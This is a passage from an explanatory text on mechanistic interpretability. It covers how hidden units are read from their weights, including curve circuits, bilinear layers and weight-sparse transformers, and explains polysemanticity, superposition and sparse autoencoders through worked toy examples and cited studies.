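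The combined image can be completely wrong. Suppose one first-layer unit detects an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right, and another has exactly opposite weights. If both have zero bias and a weight of +1 to the same second-layer unit, their weight images cancel and the combined image is blank. Yet the second-layer unit computes ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, where z is the first unit's weighted input, so it responds strongly to the edge whichever side is light.

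Real networks contain such pairs. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, edge filters in the first layer of that image classifier almost always come with a negative twin. A single filter detects an edge only at some positions, and its twin covers the gaps. Units in the next layer combine the two into edge detectors that are less sensitive to exact position. Each filter's weights form a clear image, but its contribution to the next layer makes sense only alongside its twin's.

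Reading one layer at a time avoids this problem. An investigator describes the first-layer units, then reads the second-layer unit's 50 incoming weights as a list of those descriptions. This gives a correct reading of the unit with the blank image, "edge of one kind, plus edge of the opposite kind." But any mistake in reading the first layer carries over to the second.

### Curve detectors

The best-known example of layer-by-layer reading is *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which explains how a family of ten units in InceptionV1 comes to respond to curves. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so the weights from one kind of unit to another form a small grid that shows where the feature detected by the first should appear relative to the feature detected by the second. The researchers named the units in earlier layers, then used these grids to trace how the network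 builds curve detectors from line and edge detectors.

They tested their account by using it to set the weights of a new network by hand, without training. The new network's curve units responded to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description of the weights, because an account that left out an essential step would probably have failed to produce curve detectors. But the artificial units could match the originals on curves even if the originals also respond to other things.

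The list of ten curve detectors was also incomplete, so reading those units correctly did not fully explain how the network handles curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found more curve features, which cannot be found by examining units one at a time. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features.

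### From ten digits to a vocabulary

In a language model, the list of digits becomes a list of words. A transformer predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its layers all add their outputs to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and a final table of weights, the unembedding, converts this list into one score per token. A hidden unit's outgoing weights w form a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so multiplying them by the unembedding U gives

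Uw = one number for each token in the vocabulary

The unit directly promotes the tokens with the highest numbers. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) credits work by Geva and colleagues from 2021 and 2022 with showing that the outputs of these layers can promote recognisable concepts.

The projection follows only the direct path from the unit to the output. This is the only path for a unit in the last layer, but the output of an earlier unit also passes through later layers, which can transform it. Oskin finds that the projection is unreadable in the middle of his network, where the residual stream represents information in a rotated form. Researchers can undo the rotation with a separate correction for each layer, but they fit these corrections to the model's activity, so the reading no longer comes from the weights alone.

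Oskin's network is an unusually favourable case. Its feed-forward units combine two values between 0 and 1, either as A·B ("A and B") or as A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"), and training pushes these values towards 0 or 1. By his measure, 78% of the values are clear detectors that depend on context, but only about half decode to a category of words. The units without a matching category tend to carry abstract concepts. So it may be easy to say what a unit in the middle of a language model responds to, even when no words describe what its outgoing weights promote.

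### Large weights that do nothing useful

A token that ranks high in the list does not necessarily have a connection that matters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its weights along paths between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million combined weights.

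The direct path from the token "IN" has its largest combined weight on "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The likely cause is that the model has 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so training cannot set the weight for each of the 16 million token pairs separately. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others.

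To find the connections that matter, Turner and colleagues measure how much a weight changes the model's predictions on real text. If a is the list of a weight's contributions to the output scores, its effectiveness is

½ · average of Varₚ(a)

where the variance uses the model's own probabilities p, and the average is over the text. The invented digit unit gives some intuition for this. At a value of 1, its ten contributions have an effectiveness of 0.00125 when the network is undecided between 4 and 9, and 0.5 when it is undecided between 4 and 7. The weights are identical in both cases, but their effectiveness differs by a factor of 400.

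For "IN", sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and brings plausible continuations such as "T" and "E" to the top. The connection to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best connections from "IN". Size is not always misleading, though, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to appropriate characters and punctuation.

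An effective weight can still be harmful if it makes predictions worse. Turner and colleagues also measure helpfulness, the average increase in the model's error when they remove a weight. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights, but the most effective were all helpful. For each kind of path, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01.

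Contributions that reach a unit by different paths can also cancel. One feature in the study is strongly active only on newline characters, mostly in repetitive blocks of code. It belongs to a substitute layer that Turner and colleagues trained to imitate the original hidden layer with more specialised units. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, but these weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Plotted against each other, they have a slope of −0.993, and their sum is close to constant.

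The important weights were negative. Attention boosts the feature by a similar amount on newlines and on other whitespace in code, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it from activating on them. Looking only for large positive weights would have missed this. An investigator can detect such cancellation by recording each path's contribution over many inputs and checking whether one contribution falls whenever another rises.

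In a random sample, 47.6% of the combined weights were helpful on average, which implies that even this tiny model would have tens of millions of connections to interpret after the useless ones were filtered out. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way to describe the model's parts would help more than a better filter.

### Layers that allow an exact reading

Another approach is to change the architecture so that the weights are easier to analyse. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x), and applies no ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that any output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For each digit, a symmetric matrix Q holds the weight of every pair, and the digit's score is xᵀQx. Standard linear algebra splits this into separate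 terms:

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector eᵢ is a pattern that one can display as an image, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the pattern counts for or against the digit. The terms do not interact, and they add up exactly to the score. Because of the square, a pattern and its negative have the same effect.

In networks trained on MNIST, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. One kind of negative pattern detects an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has none. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top patterns were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the network's size.

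Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. The network has to answer "true" if an image resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its pattern was the target image. The method recovered the rule from the weights alone, but only in a network built for the purpose, and it does not work on the challenge's original network.

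The eigenvectors are not hidden units, however. Consider a single hidden unit that computes x₁x₂. Its decomposition has two terms:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

A network could also use two hidden units, one for each square. Both networks compute the same function and have the same eigenvectors, but their units have different roles. The decomposition shows what the layer computes for a labelled output, but not which hidden unit does what. This also makes training runs easy to compare, because every network has an output for the digit 5 and the hidden units don't have to be matched.

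The softmax shift applies here too. Adding the same vector to every digit's outgoing weights adds the same matrix to all ten Qs, which changes the eigenvectors but not the probabilities. Subtracting the average Q from each Q before computing the eigenvectors makes them independent of the added vector. In the two-answer task, taking the difference between the outputs has the same effect.

These images also revealed overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, some patterns put large weights on rarely active pixels near the edge. Pearce and colleagues made the network misclassify digits with a mask that changes only pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. Such weights have little effect on normal images, but they are still part of what the network computes. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these patterns. Dropout made little difference, even at rates above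 50%.

The change of architecture reduces performance only slightly. On small language models, a standard alternative reached the same loss with 6% less training data, but the difference vanished when both had the same computing time. Converting an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters left its loss about 0.05 higher after a short period of further training. Interpretation is harder to scale up because deep language models have no labelled outputs at each layer. Pearce and colleagues therefore took output directions from sparse autoencoders, which depend on data. They also warn that an eigenvector may still combine several unrelated things.

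### Logical codes spread over several units

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) simplify the weights instead of the architecture. They record mainly whether each weight is positive, negative or zero, and look for repeated combinations. This loses the strength of each weight, but it also removes the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit's incoming weights, because multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change their signs.

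Most of their networks have one hidden layer and learn logical formulas such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)", where each input is 0 or 1. A hidden unit can compute "x₃ and x₆" as

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from an earlier theoretical construction in which several units repeat the same calculation. In the example that Adler and colleagues give, units 4 and 10 both have positive weights from x₃ and x₆. They call such a group of units the feature's code.

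Different codes can share units. Suppose unit 4 also has positive weights from x₂ and x₄. It then computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₆ − 1), which equals 1 when only x₂ and x₃ are on, even though neither pair is complete. Unit 10 stays off in that case, so the next layer can rule out this false positive by requiring both units to be active. Someone reading unit 4 alone would describe it as "at least two of these four inputs" and miss its role in each code. The clue to that role is that the same pair of inputs has positive weights in several units, which one can see only by comparing rows of weights.

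Adler and colleagues found these codes in trained networks far more often than expected by chance. For some of the formulas, they could extract the complete calculation without running the network on any data. They also suggest that networks fail on larger formulas when they run out of room for enough codes with little overlap. So far the method applies mainly to networks with one hidden layer and to logical tasks, where an investigator knows what kind of rule to look for. By contrast, a network that classifies digits takes shades of grey as input, and nobody knows its intermediate features in advance.

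### Training with most weights at zero

A unit with nine incoming weights is easier to read than one with 784. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with a similar loss.

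In the circuit for quotation marks, one hidden unit in the first layer is positive for both single and double opening quotes. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the closing quote is single or double. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network.

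A second circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused it to fail. Successful predictions like these about new inputs are good evidence that a reading is right. But the circuit's components have around 1,500 connections in total, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

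Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable ordinary models. Some of their units still serve several purposes, especially in harder tasks.

Cutting a circuit out of the model can also change what its units do. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits for things the model does not do. One test used a nonsense task, in which a male name had to be followed by "is" and a female name by "when". A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for choosing between "he" and "she". In another case, a unit was negative for female names in the isolated circuit but positive for male names in the complete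 model. Drori criticizes the search method, not sparse training, but the findings are a good reason to read a unit from all its connections instead of the few that remain in a circuit.

Retraining may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the computation in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with hidden units as with sparse autoencoder features. Single weights in such models are much harder to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of its effect, and keeping it only elsewhere preserved at most 25%. Rules passed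 reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

These results are compatible, because a unit in an ordinary model can have a clear role even if that role comes from hundreds of small weights added together. Few individual weights in the ordinary models had a large effect on predictions. The rules are also limited to nearby tokens and describe only when a weight matters, so some weights without a passing rule may still have a clear function.

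One unit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model is active mainly on numbers and has nine incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained a separate rule for each weight, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" is a fair summary of what the unit responds to, but it leaves out the kinds of number that the weights distinguish.

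## When one unit serves several features

"Detects numbers" is a loose summary of that unit, but it covers most of what activates it. Many units can't be summarized even this loosely. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a well-known example from 2017, an image classifier unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. That unit is polysemantic because these features are unrelated. A unit in a digit classifier that responds to 7s with and without a bar through the stem would not be polysemantic, but one that responds to closed loops and to top-left strokes might be.

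Whether two features are related can be a matter of opinion. Neuroscientists found a nerve cell that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out that the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom Friends. The cell is polysemantic if the two women count as separate features, but not if "the cast of Friends" counts as a single feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a clearer case, in which two input features vary independently and do not interact in the process that generates the data. A unit that combines them is certainly polysemantic. Researchers can build such features into artificial data, but they cannot be sure of finding them in photographs or text.

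### Recognising a mixed unit

The usual way to interpret a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for a common theme, but this can miss a second feature. Suppose a unit has values around 10 for images with closed loops and around 6 for images with a top-left stroke. The 20 images that activate it most strongly will probably all contain loops, so an investigator would call it a loop detector. Sampling images from the whole range of the unit's values would also reveal its response to the stroke.

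Automatic methods can cover every unit in a network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online post, cites a project in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older GPT-2. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity. The other 98% need not all be polysemantic, because an explanation can also fail when a neuron has a single role that is hard to put into words, or no clear pattern at all.

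Some definitions of polysemantic units include too many. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a unit as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated units for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. But two random sets of that size would share about 30% of their units, and a unit that responds to any film review would be in both top groups even though a single description fits it.

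### Units against random directions

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues cast doubt on the practice of interpreting units when they reported that single units in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random weighted combinations of units. One likely reason is that a trained layer gives similar images similar activity, so the images that score highest on almost any such combination tend to resemble one another.

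In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues tested whether units match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do, without relying on an impression of the top images. They compared the image regions that activate each unit with regions that people had labelled with concepts, and counted the concepts that matched at least one unit. They then rotated the layer's activity at random and counted again. The rotated directions matched far fewer concepts, although the layer still contained the same information. Units are therefore better candidates for interpretation than arbitrary directions. The test does not establish whether units are polysemantic, since a unit can match one labelled concept and still respond to others.

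Units are special because the activation function acts on each of them separately. For the same reason, a ReLU layer cannot be rotated without changing the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the directions of such units a privileged basis, and says that this may encourage features to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

### One word with two meanings

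Some units look polysemantic only because of the words researchers test them on. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a language-model unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers. Standard measures count two unrelated concepts, but the unit may simply respond to the word "bank".

To separate the two possibilities, Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences that used the same or different target words, with the same or different meanings. They used 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the same word in two senses produced more similar hidden activity than two words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in two senses and 0.076 for two words with the same meaning.

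They also divided this difference by the full range between pairs that shared neither word nor meaning and pairs that shared both. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, so word form matters less as the model computes the meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa's figures don't suggest that most polysemantic units are really word detectors. Their correction reclassified 6.5% of the flagged units in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average over all layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because it covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word. When they tested flagged units on ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same unit shared a word form, but this is a share of input pairs in that test, not of units in general.

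### Three features in two units

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a toy network that compresses a list x of feature values into a shorter list h of hidden values and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that one feature has in the hidden layer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with three colours, red, green and blue, in two dimensions. The best they can do is to place the directions 120 degrees apart:

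red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2)

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of red, green and blue, the two hidden units have the values

h₁ = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

Unit 1 is positive for red and negative for green and blue. Unit 2 is positive for green, negative for blue and unaffected by red, so neither unit stands for a single colour.

The readout measures how far h points in each colour's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so an active colour adds its full strength to its own reading and subtracts half that strength from each of the others. The table shows the results when b is zero.

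| Red, green, blue | h₁, h₂ | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is active, the readout recovers it exactly, because the colour makes the other readings negative and ReLU sets those readings to zero. When two equally strong colours are active, the readout shows the right pair at half their strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is also zero. Three equally strong colours cancel, leaving the same hidden values as no colour.

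Part of this loss comes from the simple readout. In the fourth row, a decoder designed for at most two active colours could still work out the amounts of red and green from the hidden values. Without that limit, no decoder could succeed, because different colours can produce the same hidden values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔), which both produce (⅓, 0).

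With more features, the readout can also give a false reading for an absent feature. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only features 1 and 3 are active, their sum points exactly towards feature 2, which lies between them. Before any bias is added, feature 2 has a reading of 0.62, while the two active features have only 0.19 each. A negative bias could remove small false readings, but here it would remove the true ones first.

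### When sharing is worth the errors

Whether superposition pays depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three colours is fully on with probability p and otherwise off, independently of the others. A network could give red and green a unit each and always guess p for blue, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The 120-degree arrangement makes no error with one active colour, an error of 0.5 with two and an error of 3 with all three. Its expected error is

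3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The two errors are equal at p = ⅓. Sharing has the smaller error at p = 0.1 (about 0.017, against 0.09 for separate units) and the larger error at p = 0.5 (0.56 against 0.25). A trained network could also adjust the bias and the lengths of the directions, which would move the crossover point.

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in training. They gave a network 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions. Sharing began with the less important features. Without the final ReLU, the network kept only the top five no matter how rare the features were.

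Even with superposition, a layer may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which features overlap but some still have directions of almost zero length. An investigator could therefore find polysemantic units in a layer that has also dropped some features.

#### How many features can fit

Large layers offer much more room for sharing than a plane does. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, measured as the absolute value of their cosine, is at least

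√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the formula gives ½, as in the colour example. For 100 directions in 50 dimensions it gives 0.10, and for 1,000 directions in the same 50 dimensions it gives only 0.14. Ten times as many features may therefore overlap only slightly more, but the formula gives a lower limit, and for some numbers of directions no arrangement achieves it.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the directions are well spread, the ReLU readout can identify the active features in almost all random combinations of up to about d/log n features. To guarantee this for every combination, they need a stricter limit of about √d, even when the directions are arranged very regularly. Their features are either on or off, and they choose the directions themselves, so the theorems show what a layer could store but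 don't establish what a layer learns to store in training.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that the width a layer needs also depends on the decoder. A single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Computing with features can require more width than storing them. For some families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

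The toy model is also limited as a guide to interpreting units because its hidden layer has no activation function. Rotating the directions for all three colours by the same angle leaves every output unchanged, but unit 2 would no longer ignore red. The model therefore explains why features share dimensions, but the particular mixture in each hidden unit is arbitrary. The same three directions would not work in a ReLU layer without changes, because ReLU units cannot take negative values.

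### Mixed units with room to spare

A layer can also contain polysemantic units when it has enough dimensions for every feature. One possibility is that the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the units. For two features A and B, the units might have the values

h₁ = 0.71(A + B), h₂ = 0.71(A − B)

Both units respond to both features, yet 0.71(h₁ + h₂) recovers A and 0.71(h₁ − h₂) recovers B, for any values of A and B. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by the behaviour of units. ReLU would set h₂ to zero whenever B is larger than A, so this rotation suits layers without an activation function better.

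*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests why mixing might occur even in ReLU layers. Training may stop at a solution that works well but leaves features mixed, especially if the features are so rare that mixing them seldom hurts performance. Two features that usually occur together may also share a unit. Or the task may call for the mixture. A network with four hidden units that learned to multiply two numbers x and y had units for x + y and x − y, as in the bilinear identity in the previous section. It learned a similar solution from every random start. One could call these units mixed, or say that the sum and the difference are the natural features for this task.

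#### Chance at the start of training

Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace some polysemantic units to the random starting weights. If training also favours sparse activity, each feature tends to end up in the unit that happened to match it best at the start, and two unrelated features may have the same best match. With n features and m units, each pair has a 1/m chance of this, so the expected number of such pairs is n(n − 1)/(2m).

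Such collisions are common even when a layer has many more units than features. With ten features and 50 units, the expected number of collisions is 0.9, and the chance of at least one is about 62%. In the toy model, about half of the collisions last. If the two features have weights of the same sign in the unit, they interfere, and one of them is pushed out. If the signs are opposite, each feature makes the other's reading negative, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the pair lasts. The number of lasting pairs is roughly n²/4m. Simulations with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units agreed with this estimate, which predicts 64 shared units in the narrowest layer and four in the widest.

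The training data in these simulations never contained two features at once. If both members of an opposite pair were active, their contributions would cancel and the network would lose both. A network trained on data in which features often occur together should therefore not pair those features this way.

#### Protection against noise

Polysemantic units can also provide backup. Suppose a layer has to represent two features, A and B, even if it loses any one unit. Duplicating each feature takes four units. Three are enough if their values are A, B and A + B, because any two of these determine both features, but the third unit is then polysemantic.

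*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) applies this idea to dropout. If a network has N layers and each loses a share D of its units, a code without redundancy retains only (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity. With error correction, the network can retain 1 − D, regardless of the number of layers. For ten layers and 20% dropout, that is 11% without redundancy and 80% with error correction.

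As evidence, they examined how the variation in a layer's activity is divided among its main directions. Variation concentrated in a few directions indicates redundancy, and more dropout generally made it more concentrated. But rotating the layer does not change this measure, so it cannot show whether the units are mixed. Several exact copies of single-purpose units would also concentrate the variation, and the earlier evidence on dropout favoured copies. Redundancy is therefore better established than the claim that redundancy produces polysemantic units.

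#### Telling the causes apart

The four causes lead to different predictions.

| Cause | Is there room for every feature? | When several features are active | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | No | Their readings interfere | A wide enough layer removes the mixing |
| Rotated features | Yes | A linear readout recovers all of them | Some rotation gives one feature per direction |
| Chance at the start | Yes | Paired features can cancel | A new random start pairs different features |
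| Redundancy | Yes | A readout can recover them even if a unit is missing | More noise in training increases the mixing |

Widening the layer helps distinguish superposition from chance. Under superposition, the pressure to share disappears once every feature has its own dimension, whereas the frequency of chance collisions only falls in proportion to 1/m. A linear readout distinguishes superposition from rotation. Shi and colleagues describe two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variance, but no linear readout can recover more than half.

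These tests are easy in toy networks, where the features are known. In a language model, researchers first have to decide what the features are, and a wider model may learn new ones. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* presents superposition as a likely cause of much of the mixing in real networks, but does not demonstrate the other causes there. The causes can also occur together, so finding one does not rule out the others.

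### Learned directions in place of units

If features do not line up with units, an investigator can look for other directions that do match them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, with its learned list, or dictionary, of directions. It calculates how strongly each entry is active in a layer's activity h, then rebuilds h:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + d

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, c and d are learned constants, and each column of D is one dictionary entry. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active entries small. In the colour example, an autoencoder with three entries could learn the three colour directions if usually only one colour is active.

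The method assumes that the best sparse description of the activity uses the same features as the network. This assumption can be wrong even if the units are already easy to interpret. Suppose one unit stands only for feature A and another only for feature B. Each feature is independently active 90% of the time, so both are active 81% of the time and each is active alone 9% of the time. The table compares possible dictionaries, where "both" is the direction halfway between A and B.

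| Dictionary entries | Expected squared error | Average number of active entries |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| A, B | 0 | 1.8 |
| A, both | 0.045 | 0.99 |
| B, both | 0.045 | 0.99 |
| A, B, both | 0 | 0.99 |

Even when the network stays the same, the autoencoder's best entries depend on how many it has room for. With one entry, it does best with a blend of the two features. With two, the correct pair is A and B, but if the penalty for each active entry is more than about 0.056, replacing one of them with "both" scores better. Pairing "both" with A then scores as well as pairing it with B, so the random start could decide which pair an autoencoder learns. With three entries, "both" becomes a separate feature alongside A and B.

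*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) presents a general theory in which such errors depend on how often features are active together, not on whether they are correlated. A and B fit this theory because they are independent but usually active together. The theory predicts that small dictionaries can split features as well as blend them. Real features are active much less than 90% of the time, so these errors need not be as severe in practice.

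Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can learn different features, and one feature can split into several dictionary entries. Shi and colleagues and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, both list these problems among the method's known failures. Showing that a learned direction has a repeatable meaning therefore poses the same difficulty as it does for a unit, and the investigator's choice of dictionary size adds a further complication.

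Features in sparse autoencoders can also fail to separate the senses of ambiguous words. Ait Hou and Hwa tested existing autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, and found that 18–36% of the features active on ambiguous words did not distinguish between their senses. Increasing the number of features for GPT-2 from 32,000 to 128,000 made almost no difference. One feature, automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", was active on 47.5% of all inputs and did not distinguish between the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. But a feature that is active on almost half of all inputs cannot identify a particular word either, so it may have no useful short description.

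The earlier doubt about random directions also applies to sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions during training. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

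### The case for going back to units

Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argue that researchers gave up on units too early. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers of 14,336 hidden units each, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

For each of four kinds of sentence, researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit affects the model's choice of verb, and tested the result on 40 other pairs. They kept the most influential units, fixed all the others at their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also did the reverse, fixing the selected units to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 units were enough for an almost perfect result on both tests, counting a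 unit separately at each position in the sentence.

Earlier comparisons had made units look much worse than sparse autoencoder features, partly because they tested the layer's output rather than the units themselves. In that output, the outgoing weights have mixed the units together, and no activation function singles out individual values. Using the units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Units also have the practical advantage of being exact parts of the model, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction always leaves some error.

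In a second test, Arora and colleagues asked a chat-tuned version of the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 influential units, they selected 23 with meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" unit made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

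This is good evidence that single units can have clear effects, and a good reason for future work on learned directions to include units as a comparison. It does not establish that each unit has a single meaning. To help the model choose between "is" and "are", a unit only has to carry information about singular and plural in those sentences, and it may do something else in other text. Some unit descriptions in the Dallas circuit also don't fit their groups well. The group for saying "Austin" includes a unit for words ending in "un", and the "Dallas" group includes one that responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 units by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

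### An exact role without a short description

A polysemantic unit may have no short description, but it can still have an exact role. In the colour example, 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃ describes unit 2 completely, and we can calculate from the weights what would happen without it. If the unit is fixed at zero, red still has a reading of 1, but green alone and blue alone each give readings of 0.25 for green and 0.25 for blue. The unit therefore distinguishes green from blue without representing either colour.

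In the first section's terms, such a meaning is recoverable but not single. Whether it is also repeatable depends on why the unit is polysemantic. The units for x + y and x − y reappear when researchers retrain the multiplication network, but a unit that responds to both dogs and aeroplanes because of its starting weights probably will not.

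## Testing a reading by intervention and across training runs

A reading of a hidden unit leads to predictions, whether it came from the weights or from a set of examples. If a unit in the digit network detects closed loops, it should be active on new images with loops and inactive on the rest. Switching it off should change how the network classifies images with loops. If the reading holds for digit networks in general, networks trained from other random starts should also contain a loop detector. A reading can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

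### Predicting a unit's activity

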